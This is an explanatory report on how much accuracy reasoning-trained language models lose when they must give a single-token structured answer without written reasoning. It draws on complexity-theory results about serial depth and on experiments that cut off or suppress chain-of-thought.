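# Reasoning-trained language models and single-token structured answers: what is lost when the model cannot reason in writing first

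## What a single-token answer is and what could be lost

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. The leading developers now train their flagship models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which has greatly improved accuracy on mathematics, programming and science questions. Much of the software that calls these models needs only one value, such as a yes or no, an option letter, or a score from 1 to 5. Getting that value immediately costs less and is faster, but it removes the written steps that the model was trained to rely on. How much of the improvement remains is hard to measure, partly because people who say that a model "loses the benefit of reasoning" can mean two different things.

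### Tokens, passes and written steps

A token is a small piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. For example, one common method splits "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens: two for "Leiden", one for each of the other words and one for the full stop (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*).

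A forward pass is one run of the input through the network's layers. It produces a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To produce a sentence, the software uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. Each pass after the first can also use everything the model has written so far.

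Written reasoning, or chain-of-thought, is the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. It can help because once the model has written "17 × 6 = 102", every later forward pass can use the 102 instead of recomputing it. A one-pass answer has no intermediate text because it comes from a single forward pass over the question.

Any capable model will write some reasoning if prompted, but reasoning training makes the writing habitual and much better. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a method that starts with a model trained only to predict text. The company gave this model questions with checkable answers, using a template with instructions to reason first and then answer. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded attempts for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, and nothing scored the content of the reasoning. Each attempt's reward,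 minus the average for the 16 attempts and divided by their standard deviation, determined how strongly training pushed the model towards or away from that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and only correctness counts, the right ones get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. This is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than from worked solutions.

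During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the replies grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-AI also trained smaller models on the large model's reasoning. "Reasoning-trained model" covers both kinds here. Both AIME figures measure answers given after written reasoning, and the training rewarded only such answers. Any improvement in one-pass answers would therefore have been a side effect, and the 62-point rise doesn't measure it.

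### One ticket, three arrangements

In an invented support ticket, a customer writes, "I haven't been able to log in since Tuesday. My card expired last month and I've had two emails about a failed payment." The company has four teams, labeled billing (A), technical support (B), account access (C) and shipping (D). Its rules send login problems to account access unless an unpaid bill caused the lock. Those cases go to billing, so the right answer is A.

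The company's software needs a typed answer, meaning a value of a declared kind, in this case one of four letters. A schema formally specifies the fields an output must have and the values each field may take.

The least restrictive arrangement lets the model write freely before the schema applies. vLLM, a program developers use to run open models, supports this. Its *Reasoning Outputs* describes how it returns the reasoning in a separate field, and in its *OpenAI Chat Completion Structured Outputs With Reasoning* the schema constrains only the final output. For the ticket, the model might note the failed login, then the expired card and the payment emails, then the exception in the rules, and end with A. A prompt can achieve much the same result. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide for developers, has the model write its analysis between one pair of tags and a single label from a fixed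 list between another, and the code then uses the label to route the ticket.

Reasoning can also go inside the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation of a feature that makes replies conform to a schema, gives the example of an algebra tutor. Its schema has a list of steps, each with an explanation and a result, followed by a field for the final answer. The example has five steps before the solution of 8x + 7 = −23. A ticket schema could likewise have a text field for the analysis, followed by a field for the team. The order matters because the model fills the fields from left to right, so an analysis written after the answer cannot change it. Software can enforce a schema by constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. Any accuracy lost to such rules while the model still has room to reason is the format cost, which is separate from the loss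 caused by having no room to reason.

In the strictest arrangement, the model must give its answer letter immediately. A reasoning-trained model would normally write its reasoning first. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) prevents this in DeepSeek-R1 by writing the beginning of the reply for the model. This text contains the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the start of a data record up to and including the opening quotation mark of its answer field. The model may then add exactly one token, which is enough for a letter but too short for an argument.

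In a forced answer, the experimenter begins the answer for the model and cuts it off after a few tokens. A requested answer is one where the prompt asks for the answer alone but the model can still write whatever it likes. Many studies treat the two as the same thing. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons between reasoned and direct answers and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition. In the paper's own tests, 29 models with downloadable weights answered at length a third of the time, even when told to show no working under any circumstances. Some of these long answers only repeated the question, but about two thirds of those to competition mathematics problems contained a real reasoning step.

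The measured benefit of written reasoning can depend heavily on how the direct answer is obtained. On 398 competition problems, with the reasoning mode of the commercial model Qwen4-Max switched off, prompting it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. Ariel and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the requested answers, 79% of which ran long. The usual remedy is to switch reasoning off, but three leading developers no longer allow this on their current flagship models. Forcing an answer, by beginning the reply and cutting it short, can change how some models answer for reasons unrelated to reasoning, but it is still closer to a true one-pass answer than requesting one. Ariel and colleagues allowed forced answers of up to 16 tokens because a number or a formula often needs several, whereas an option letter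 needs only one pass.

### Reading the letter from the probabilities

A one-pass answer needs no generated text. The software runs the network once over the ticket, the rules and the list of teams, looks up the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D, and applies the softmax to those four alone:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$. With invented logits for the ticket, the sum runs as follows.

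| Option | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, billing | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| B, technical support | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| C, account access | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| D, shipping | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 31.19 | 1.00 |

The model's answer, C, has a probability of 64% but is wrong. "Log in" points towards account access, and applying the exception for unpaid bills takes one more step. Billing comes second at 24%, which a reader would not see from the letter alone. Such probabilities are useful in their own right if they are well calibrated, meaning that answers given 64% are right about 64% of the time.

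Restricting the softmax to four tokens also hides how much probability the model gives to all the other tokens in the vocabulary. If the exponentials of those other tokens added up to 93.6, the table would be the same, but the four letters would hold only a quarter of the total probability, C's share of the whole would be 0.16, and the most likely continuation might well be a word such as "The".

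An evaluator using a commercial model often sees only the 20 most likely first tokens, with the logarithms of their probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) keeps the valid letters, converts their logarithms back to probabilities and rescales these to sum to one. An option missing from the 20 receives a share of the leftover probability, capped at the probability of the least likely observed option, so its value is partly a guess. The method also needs each letter to be a single token, which was true of A to J with all the main tokenizers in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026). That paper warns that its letter probabilities are for the first token, and that the answer a model reaches after written reasoning can have a very different probability.

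The first token of a reply can be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token would be read as option A. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *My Answer is C* that the letter with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer the model goes on to write, especially in models heavily tuned on conversation or safety data. Cappelletti and colleagues tried starting the reply with a short phrase announcing an answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, this raised the score of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 72.1%, though most of the eight models gained far less. Anyone who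 took 33.9% as Gemma's one-pass ability would wrongly blame the lack of reasoning for 38 points that a different opening phrase recovers.

The order of the options can also affect the answer. If the teams rotate through the letters, a model that keeps choosing C is choosing a different team each time. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotated the options in this way for 41 model versions on 12 benchmarks and counted the questions on which the chosen content changed. The share of such questions fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), and the changes clustered on questions where the top two options were close in probability. One-pass answers are therefore least stable when the model is least sure. Averaging over several orders gives a steadier figure than using a single order.

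### Two meanings of "losing the benefit"

Let R be a reasoning-trained model and I a comparable model without that training. Three accuracies are enough to describe the problem: those of R with written reasoning, R in one pass, and I in one pass.

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} - I_{\text{one pass}} = (R_{\text{reasoning}} - R_{\text{one pass}}) + (R_{\text{one pass}} - I_{\text{one pass}})$$

The first bracket is the suppression loss, the accuracy R loses when it cannot write. The second is the retained gain, R's remaining accuracy lead over I when neither can write. R's one-pass accuracy is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the equation holds for any scores.

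In an invented example, R scores 85 with reasoning and 55 in one pass, and I scores 50 in one pass. R's full lead is 35 points, of which 30 are suppression loss and 5 are retained gain.

The claim that R "loses the benefit" without written reasoning may refer to the suppression loss of 30, which compares R with itself under two conditions and doesn't involve model I. It may instead mean that R without its writing is no better than an ordinary model, which is a claim about the retained gain of 5 and requires comparing both models. Either claim can be true without the other. If model I scored 40 in one pass and R's scores stayed the same, the suppression loss would still be 30, but R would lead by 15 and clearly be the better one-pass classifier. If model I scored 60, the retained gain would be −5, meaning that R's training had left it worse at immediate answers than the model without that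 training, however well R does when it can write first. A team deciding whether to pay for R's reasoning needs the suppression loss, and a team choosing a model for a job that allows no reasoning needs the retained gain.

Reasoning training does not account for all 35 points, because the model without it can also write out steps if a prompt asks for them. Suppose that model then scores 70. Reasoning training is now worth 15 points when both models write out steps and 5 when neither does, so a third of its effect survives in one pass. The same 5 points are only a seventh of the full 35. A statement that "most of the benefit disappears" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the benefit is the 15 points or the 35.

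### Where one-pass answers are in use

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the oldest case. Testing dozens of models on thousands of questions takes little compute because each question needs only one pass, and nobody has to interpret free text because the answer is a letter. Automated graders, which are models that score the output of other models, also often work without written reasoning. For the later stages of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI trained a helpfulness grader that had the same architecture as the main model, with an added output that predicts a single preference score. This output is a number instead of a letter, but it raises the same question of what the network can judge before writing anything.

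Classification is the largest area of use for single-token answers. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) lists spam detection, label suggestions and prioritisation among the natural uses of decision models. These are a new kind of product that returns probabilities over the caller's options from one pass and writes no text. Agents, which are models that software runs in a loop with access to tools, also make many small choices, such as which tool to call, which specialist model gets the request, and whether to stop and ask a person. A few hundred tokens of reasoning for each choice soon add up in time and cost.

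Developers can also reduce how much the model has to work out in one pass. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a refund example in which the model estimates only whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the limit. The same approach would work for the login ticket. The software could ask the model whether the customer is locked out and whether a payment has failed, then use a line of code to handle the exception for unpaid bills.

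## What theory says one forward pass can compute

In the refund and login examples, ordinary code does the last steps of the reasoning. How much the code must do depends on how many dependent steps the model can carry out in a single pass. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they require, gives a partial answer. It sets an upper limit on what one pass can compute and proves that written steps raise that limit. The limit matters far more for long chains of dependent steps than for most everyday typed questions.

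### Layers and written tokens

Almost all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using a mechanism called attention to draw on what the layer below computed for that token and the earlier ones. A layer does many calculations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of layer 10 has to wait for layer 11. A 60-layer model that answers immediately therefore has 60 layers of serial computation, each depending on the one before, however hard the question is.

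If the same model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it runs 2,000 passes to write them and one more for the answer, so up to 2,001 × 60 = 120,060 layers can build on one another. Layer 10 of a later pass can read what layer 9 computed for earlier tokens, but the only information that gets from layer 60 back to layer 1 is the token the model wrote. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must go through the written text.

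Because a layer contains many operations, they also give a finer count that breaks a pass into operations on at most two numbers each. Adding up n numbers then takes about log₂ n rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, this gives at most 11,662 serial steps at the maximum input length, and halving the input removes only 20 of them. A longer question therefore gets almost no extra serial steps, though it may need many more.

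### Five cups and eight swaps

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses balls that trade places to illustrate the problem. A version with cups is easy to work by hand. Five cups stand in places 1 to 5, with a marble under the cup in place 1. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 2 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. The question "Where is the marble?" has a typed answer with five options.

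After each swap, the marble is in place 3, 5, 5, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. A model that can reason in writing can produce this list. Each forward pass looks up the last place written and the next swap, then writes the new place. A longer sequence takes more tokens, but the work per token stays the same.

A single pass has no such list, but it can reach the answer in fewer sequential steps. The combined effect of swaps 7 and 8 doesn't depend on where the marble is. Together they move whatever is in place 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 3. The pass can therefore merge neighbouring swaps in parallel, then merge the results. The table gives the destination of the cup that starts in each place.

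| Round | Swaps merged | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last row correctly sends the marble from place 1 to place 4, after three rounds instead of eight steps. With 1,024 swaps, this method takes ten rounds. It takes more work in total because every block must keep track of all five places, but a forward pass can do a lot of work in parallel.

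*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) turns the same idea into a transformer design that needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. If each swap is one token, 8 swaps need 17 layers and 8,192 need 57. One more swap raises the requirement to 61, which is more than the 60-layer model has. The model can't add layers as the sequence grows, so this design is guaranteed to work only up to 8,192 swaps. A cleverer design might handle more with 60 layers, so this is not a proven limit.

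They then trained small transformers on a closely related task with five objects, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 steps, and measured how many steps into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the design. Their fitted line predicts about 23 steps for a 6-layer model and about 310 for a 24-layer model. Extra width helped far less. At six layers, doubling the width added about seven steps. These models were trained only on this task, so a general language model, which also has to interpret the wording, may well handle fewer steps with the same number of layers.

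### What the theorems prove

The formal results concern transformers with a fixed number of layers as the input length n grows without limit. They compare these transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and all except NOT can take any number of inputs.

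According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. This assumes its internal numbers have about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length. With a fixed number of bits, the limit drops to AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Real models use a fixed number of bits, but theorists usually allow log n because otherwise a model can't spread its attention evenly over a long input.

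Following swaps among five or more objects is one of the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to log n, as the table of merged swaps does. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in this family can be converted into it. If a fixed-depth transformer could follow every sequence of swaps, however long, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta list as open even whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is believed to be much larger. The claim that one pass can't track swaps therefore rests on a conjecture, and it means that one pass will fail on some sequences once they are long enough.

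How much written steps help depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared a transformer that writes t(n) tokens before answering with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

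The left side means that a transformer that writes t(n) tokens can do anything the machine can do in about t(n) steps. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine: its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, the transformer adds up the moves so far and looks back to the machine's last visit there. The right side means that the machine can solve anything the transformer solves with those tokens in at most about t(n)² + n² steps (the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored).

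| Written tokens for input length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the five cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The left side needs idealised assumptions: precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length, attention that splits evenly among the best-matching tokens and ignores the current one, and a slightly generalised form of the scaling step inside each layer. The right side holds with or without the last two. The second row is a later improvement from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A few written tokens on a very long input therefore add little in theory. Writing more tokens doesn't help either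 if they carry no results. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a fixed-depth model stays inside TC⁰ even when its input is padded with a great many blank tokens, which add room for parallel computation but no depth.

Li and colleagues used a different proof to reach a similar conclusion, that T written tokens let a transformer evaluate any circuit with T gates, even at fixed precision. Each token is the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the gate's inputs, the network computes its output, and the model writes that output as a token. Later passes can then use the value from the first layer onward, so the circuit can be deeper than the network. The proof allows different weights for each input length, a more permissive assumption than Merrill and Sabharwal's.

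They also trained small transformers to compose long sequences of permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one of five. With written steps, even shallow models learned the task. They trained a third group to predict the partial results at the matching points of the input, but these models could not write the results down and read them back. This group also failed, so the extra information in the training data doesn't explain why the models with written steps succeeded.

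### A grammar with no room for reasoning

The same argument applies to schemas. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves it for grammars, or sets of rules for which outputs are valid, that permit only finitely many outputs. These outputs have a maximum length, so the model can write at most a fixed number of tokens. Each pass corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, and a fixed number of such circuits in a row still has fixed depth, so the whole process stays within TC⁰.

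Their example is the yes-or-no question of whether a network of one-way links contains a route from point s to point t. The grammar permits only one token, so the model gets one pass. The problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. Unless TC⁰ and NL are equal, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always answer it correctly under that grammar, however it is trained. A suitable transformer can do so if it is allowed to write before answering.

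The remedy is to add a reasoning part R in front of the original grammar G:

$$G_a \to R\,G$$

Banerjee and colleagues prove in *CRANE* that for any polynomial-time Turing machine, some fixed-depth transformer, with a suitable R, can write out the machine's steps and then give its answer in the form G requires. The software blocks invalid tokens throughout, so a model that must answer immediately loses power because it has no room to write out the steps, not because of the blocking. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking removes only invalid answers once the prompt, format and reasoning are fixed. The CRANE proof shows only that a suitable transformer exists, not that any particular trained model will use the extra room well.

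For the support ticket, the first result applies to a schema that permits only A, B, C or D, but not to one that allows an unlimited text field before the letter. If the developer caps that field at 2,000 tokens, the number of possible outputs is finite and the first result applies again, even though the 60-layer model can now use up to 120,060 layers. The theorem applies equally to 1 token and 2,000 because neither number grows with the input.

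### What reasoning training can change

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not its number of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much serial computation a model can do between written tokens. Developers can calculate it from the model's design alone, so it stays the same after ordinary reinforcement learning, training on another model's reasoning, or training to fit several reasoning steps into one pass. If a reasoning-trained model and its ordinary counterpart share a design, they have the same limit on serial computation when answering in one pass.

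Below that ceiling, training can change a great deal. It can replace a poor method with a better one, such as merging swaps in pairs instead of following them one at a time, and it can store in the weights what a model would otherwise have to work out. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026), the report on an open decision model, cites transformers that play chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The theorems therefore allow a retained gain above zero, but they suggest that the gain will be hardest to keep on problems with long chains of dependent steps, where the suppression loss should also be largest.

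Some newer designs weaken the link between the number of layers and depth. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times within a pass. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's Astra may work this way, though the company's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Other models include recurrent layers, which carry a running state from one token to the next, so serial depth can grow with the length of the input. Merrill and colleagues found that popular early versions such as Mamba are still limited to TC⁰, because their updates are simple enough to compute in parallel. More expressive versions can go beyond TC⁰. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a linear recurrent network can track n objects with a state of only n − 1 dimensions. Sheffield and colleagues describe Kimi-K3, an open model with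 a recurrent component called Gated DeltaNet, as unusually deep for its number of layers.

### How far this applies to real questions

The theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so a proof of impossibility may not apply at the lengths a developer cares about. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough circuit could contain a table of all the right answers. In theory, a fixed-precision, fixed-depth transformer also can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of ones, yet Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough to learn this in practice.

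The login ticket needs perhaps four dependent steps: linking the expired card and the emails to a failed payment, the failed payment to an unpaid bill, the unpaid bill to the exception in the rules, and the exception to billing. Merrill and Sabharwal's design handles eight swaps in 17 layers, so if a 60-layer model answers C, lack of depth is an unlikely explanation. More probably, its training never taught it to apply the exception within one pass, and different training might. The same caution applies to the measured failures of decision models on serial tasks, discussed later, because a model can fail at a task that needs far fewer layers than it has.

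A long text can also contain only a short chain. Only five of the eight swaps moved the marble, and an item in a forty-page report may change hands only twice. Some long sequences need no tracking. Whether a light switch is on depends only on how many times someone pressed it, which is a counting problem in TC⁰.

Models can exploit such regularities, and the result may look like tracking on a test. For example, an even number of swaps can produce only 60 of the 120 possible arrangements of five cups. A model that only counts the swaps can therefore double its chance of guessing the full arrangement, though the count doesn't help it guess where a particular marble is. Typed answers also make guessing easier. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a task in which people or objects on a line swap positions and the model must say whether one is to the right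 or left of another, so random guessing is right half the time.

Many typed questions hardly require a chain of dependent steps. Ding and colleagues, for example, list choosing the queue for a ticket and judging whether an action is irreversible among the uses of their model. Such questions usually depend on many clues that the network can weigh in parallel, which is what a forward pass does best. The serial-depth argument therefore gives no reason to expect written reasoning to help with them, and any loss from suppressing it would need another explanation.

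## Experiments that take written reasoning away from the same model

The serial-depth argument predicts a large suppression loss on problems with long chains of dependent steps and a small one on questions that mostly require weighing clues. One way to test this is to run the same model with and without written reasoning, so that its weights and layers stay the same. Getting a capable model to answer without reasoning is hard, and some published results understate the benefit of reasoning because the model reasoned in both conditions.

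### Which tasks lose the most

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons, from 110 conference papers, between prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that asked for the answer directly. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or following a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

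Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written reasoning raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but little or not at all on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Written reasoning mainly improved execution, and a conventional solver given the model's equations did better still. This supports having ordinary code take over the last steps, as in the refund example.

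The models in these comparisons wrote reasoning because a prompt told them to, so the gains don't measure what reasoning-trained models lose when their reasoning is suppressed. The models were also asked, rather than forced, to answer directly. Sprague and colleagues checked that the answer came early in the output on average, but a model could still reason before answering. Ariel and colleagues still found the difference between task types when they retested it with 28 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. The algorithmic tasks gained 14.5 points more than the language tasks when the baseline was requested direct answers, and 18.2 points more when it was forced ones.

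According to Ariel and colleagues, a 2025 report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues on "the decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting" found that asking for reasoning helped ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, but added almost nothing for dedicated reasoning models. Those models reason whether or not the prompt asks them to, so they may still lose a great deal when they cannot reason in writing.

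### Cutting the reasoning short

Some studies allow part of the usual reasoning instead of all or none. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 normally used on mathematics problems, then limited them to 10, 30, 50 or 70% of that number. They also tested the models with an instruction to give the final answer without any reasoning. With this instruction and no token limit, three of the four models solved only 3 to 10% of problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, though Gemini solved 50%.

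In the budget tests on AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini did worse with reduced reasoning than with none. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when it reasoned and 53% when told not to. At 30% of its usual tokens, the figures were 7% and 47%. Gemini solved 17% with a tenth of its usual reasoning and 67% with none. Grok was the exception and still solved 83% at the smallest budget. Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain of reasoning misleads the model.

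A simpler explanation is that some replies ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The paper counted a problem as solved only if the model produced the correct final answer, so these replies would count as wrong however good their reasoning was. The no-reasoning condition also may not measure direct answers. The paper describes each limit as a share of the tokens the same model used in the same condition. A tenth of a bare three-digit answer is less than one token, so if that limit applied there, Gemini must have written far more than an answer to score 67%. The sample also looks small, since the reported percentages all fit a set of about 30 problems.

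Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, avoided the first problem. They let each model reason at full length, cut the saved reasoning at a chosen number of tokens, closed it, and read the probabilities of the option letters from a single forward pass. A run that finished before the cut kept its own answer. Cutting at zero tokens gives a true one-pass answer from a reasoning-trained model. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options, and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. The last column of the table shows the suppression loss.

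| Model and test | No reasoning | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Full reasoning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 43.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 57.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.4 | 42.4 | 53.5 | 62.6 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.9 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.9 | 51.5 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 30.8 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | | |
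| Qwen3-4B | 39.0 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 52.6 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 76.8 | 26.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.4 | 64.1 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.4 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 30.0 |

The models range from 4 billion to about 120 billion parameters, yet they all lose between 26 and 31 points on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figures are less certain because each accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points either way. In all ten rows, models scored higher with 512 tokens of reasoning, finished or not, than with none. This makes it unlikely that partial reasoning generally misleads models, although these models differ from those tested on AIME and the questions are easier.

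A few hundred tokens of reasoning recover much more of the loss in some models than in others. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b regains 23 of the 30 points it lost when allowed 512 tokens, while Qwen3-14B regains only 10 of 26. The main reason is that gpt-oss-120b finishes 73% of its runs within that limit and Qwen3-14B only 19%. The gpt-oss models also have an effort setting, and Carlon and colleagues found that answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate after completed low- or medium-effort reasoning than after high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. When only a short delay is acceptable, a setting that makes the model finish early is therefore better than stopping a long run partway.

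The benefit depends on what the tokens contain. Replacing Qwen3-14B's partial reasoning with an equally long piece of its reasoning about another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. Random tokens reduced accuracy less, but still left it well below the original level. This fits the theoretical result that blank tokens add no depth, since the model gains from reading its own intermediate results.

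### Requested and forced answers

Carlon and colleagues could close the reasoning themselves because they ran the models on their own computers. Most evaluators just ask for the answer. Ariel and colleagues measured the effect of that request on 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. The models answered questions from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and the 398 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 that have numeric answers. Because small changes in a prompt can change accuracy, the researchers ran each condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

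Each model answered every question with step-by-step reasoning, by request and with a forced answer. The forced answer began inside an answer box and could be up to 16 tokens long.

Forced answers could be at most 16 tokens long. Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds that limit, and they use w for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. Across models, w averaged 43% on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, and on GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100%. Model size did not predict w well. In a follow-up with larger models, w on GSM8K was 41% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 27% for a related model with 8 billion, and close to 0% for a Mistral model with 675 billion.

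Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, so another language model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for at least one step that the question didn't state. It found such a step in at most 1% of short answers, but in 44% of long answers on BIG-Bench Hard and 63% on GSM8K, compared with the two thirds already mentioned for competition mathematics.

That changed the scores considerably. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length when asked for the answer alone, their answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for answers with step-by-step reasoning. The "direct" answers had therefore gained about 20 of the 29 points that reasoning could add. On questions where the requested answer was short, forced answers scored slightly higher than direct ones, at 27.9% against 24.3%.

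The wording of the request also affected how long the answers were. With no instruction about working, every requested answer on GSM8K was long, compared with a third under the outright ban mentioned earlier. Accuracy on requested answers rose and fell with w, while forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings. Showing five example questions with bare answers reduced w more than any instruction did, from 43.7% to 4.0% on GSM8K. The examples therefore appeared to lower accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested condition, where they removed written reasoning, and to raise it by 2.9 points in the forced condition, which already allowed no written reasoning.

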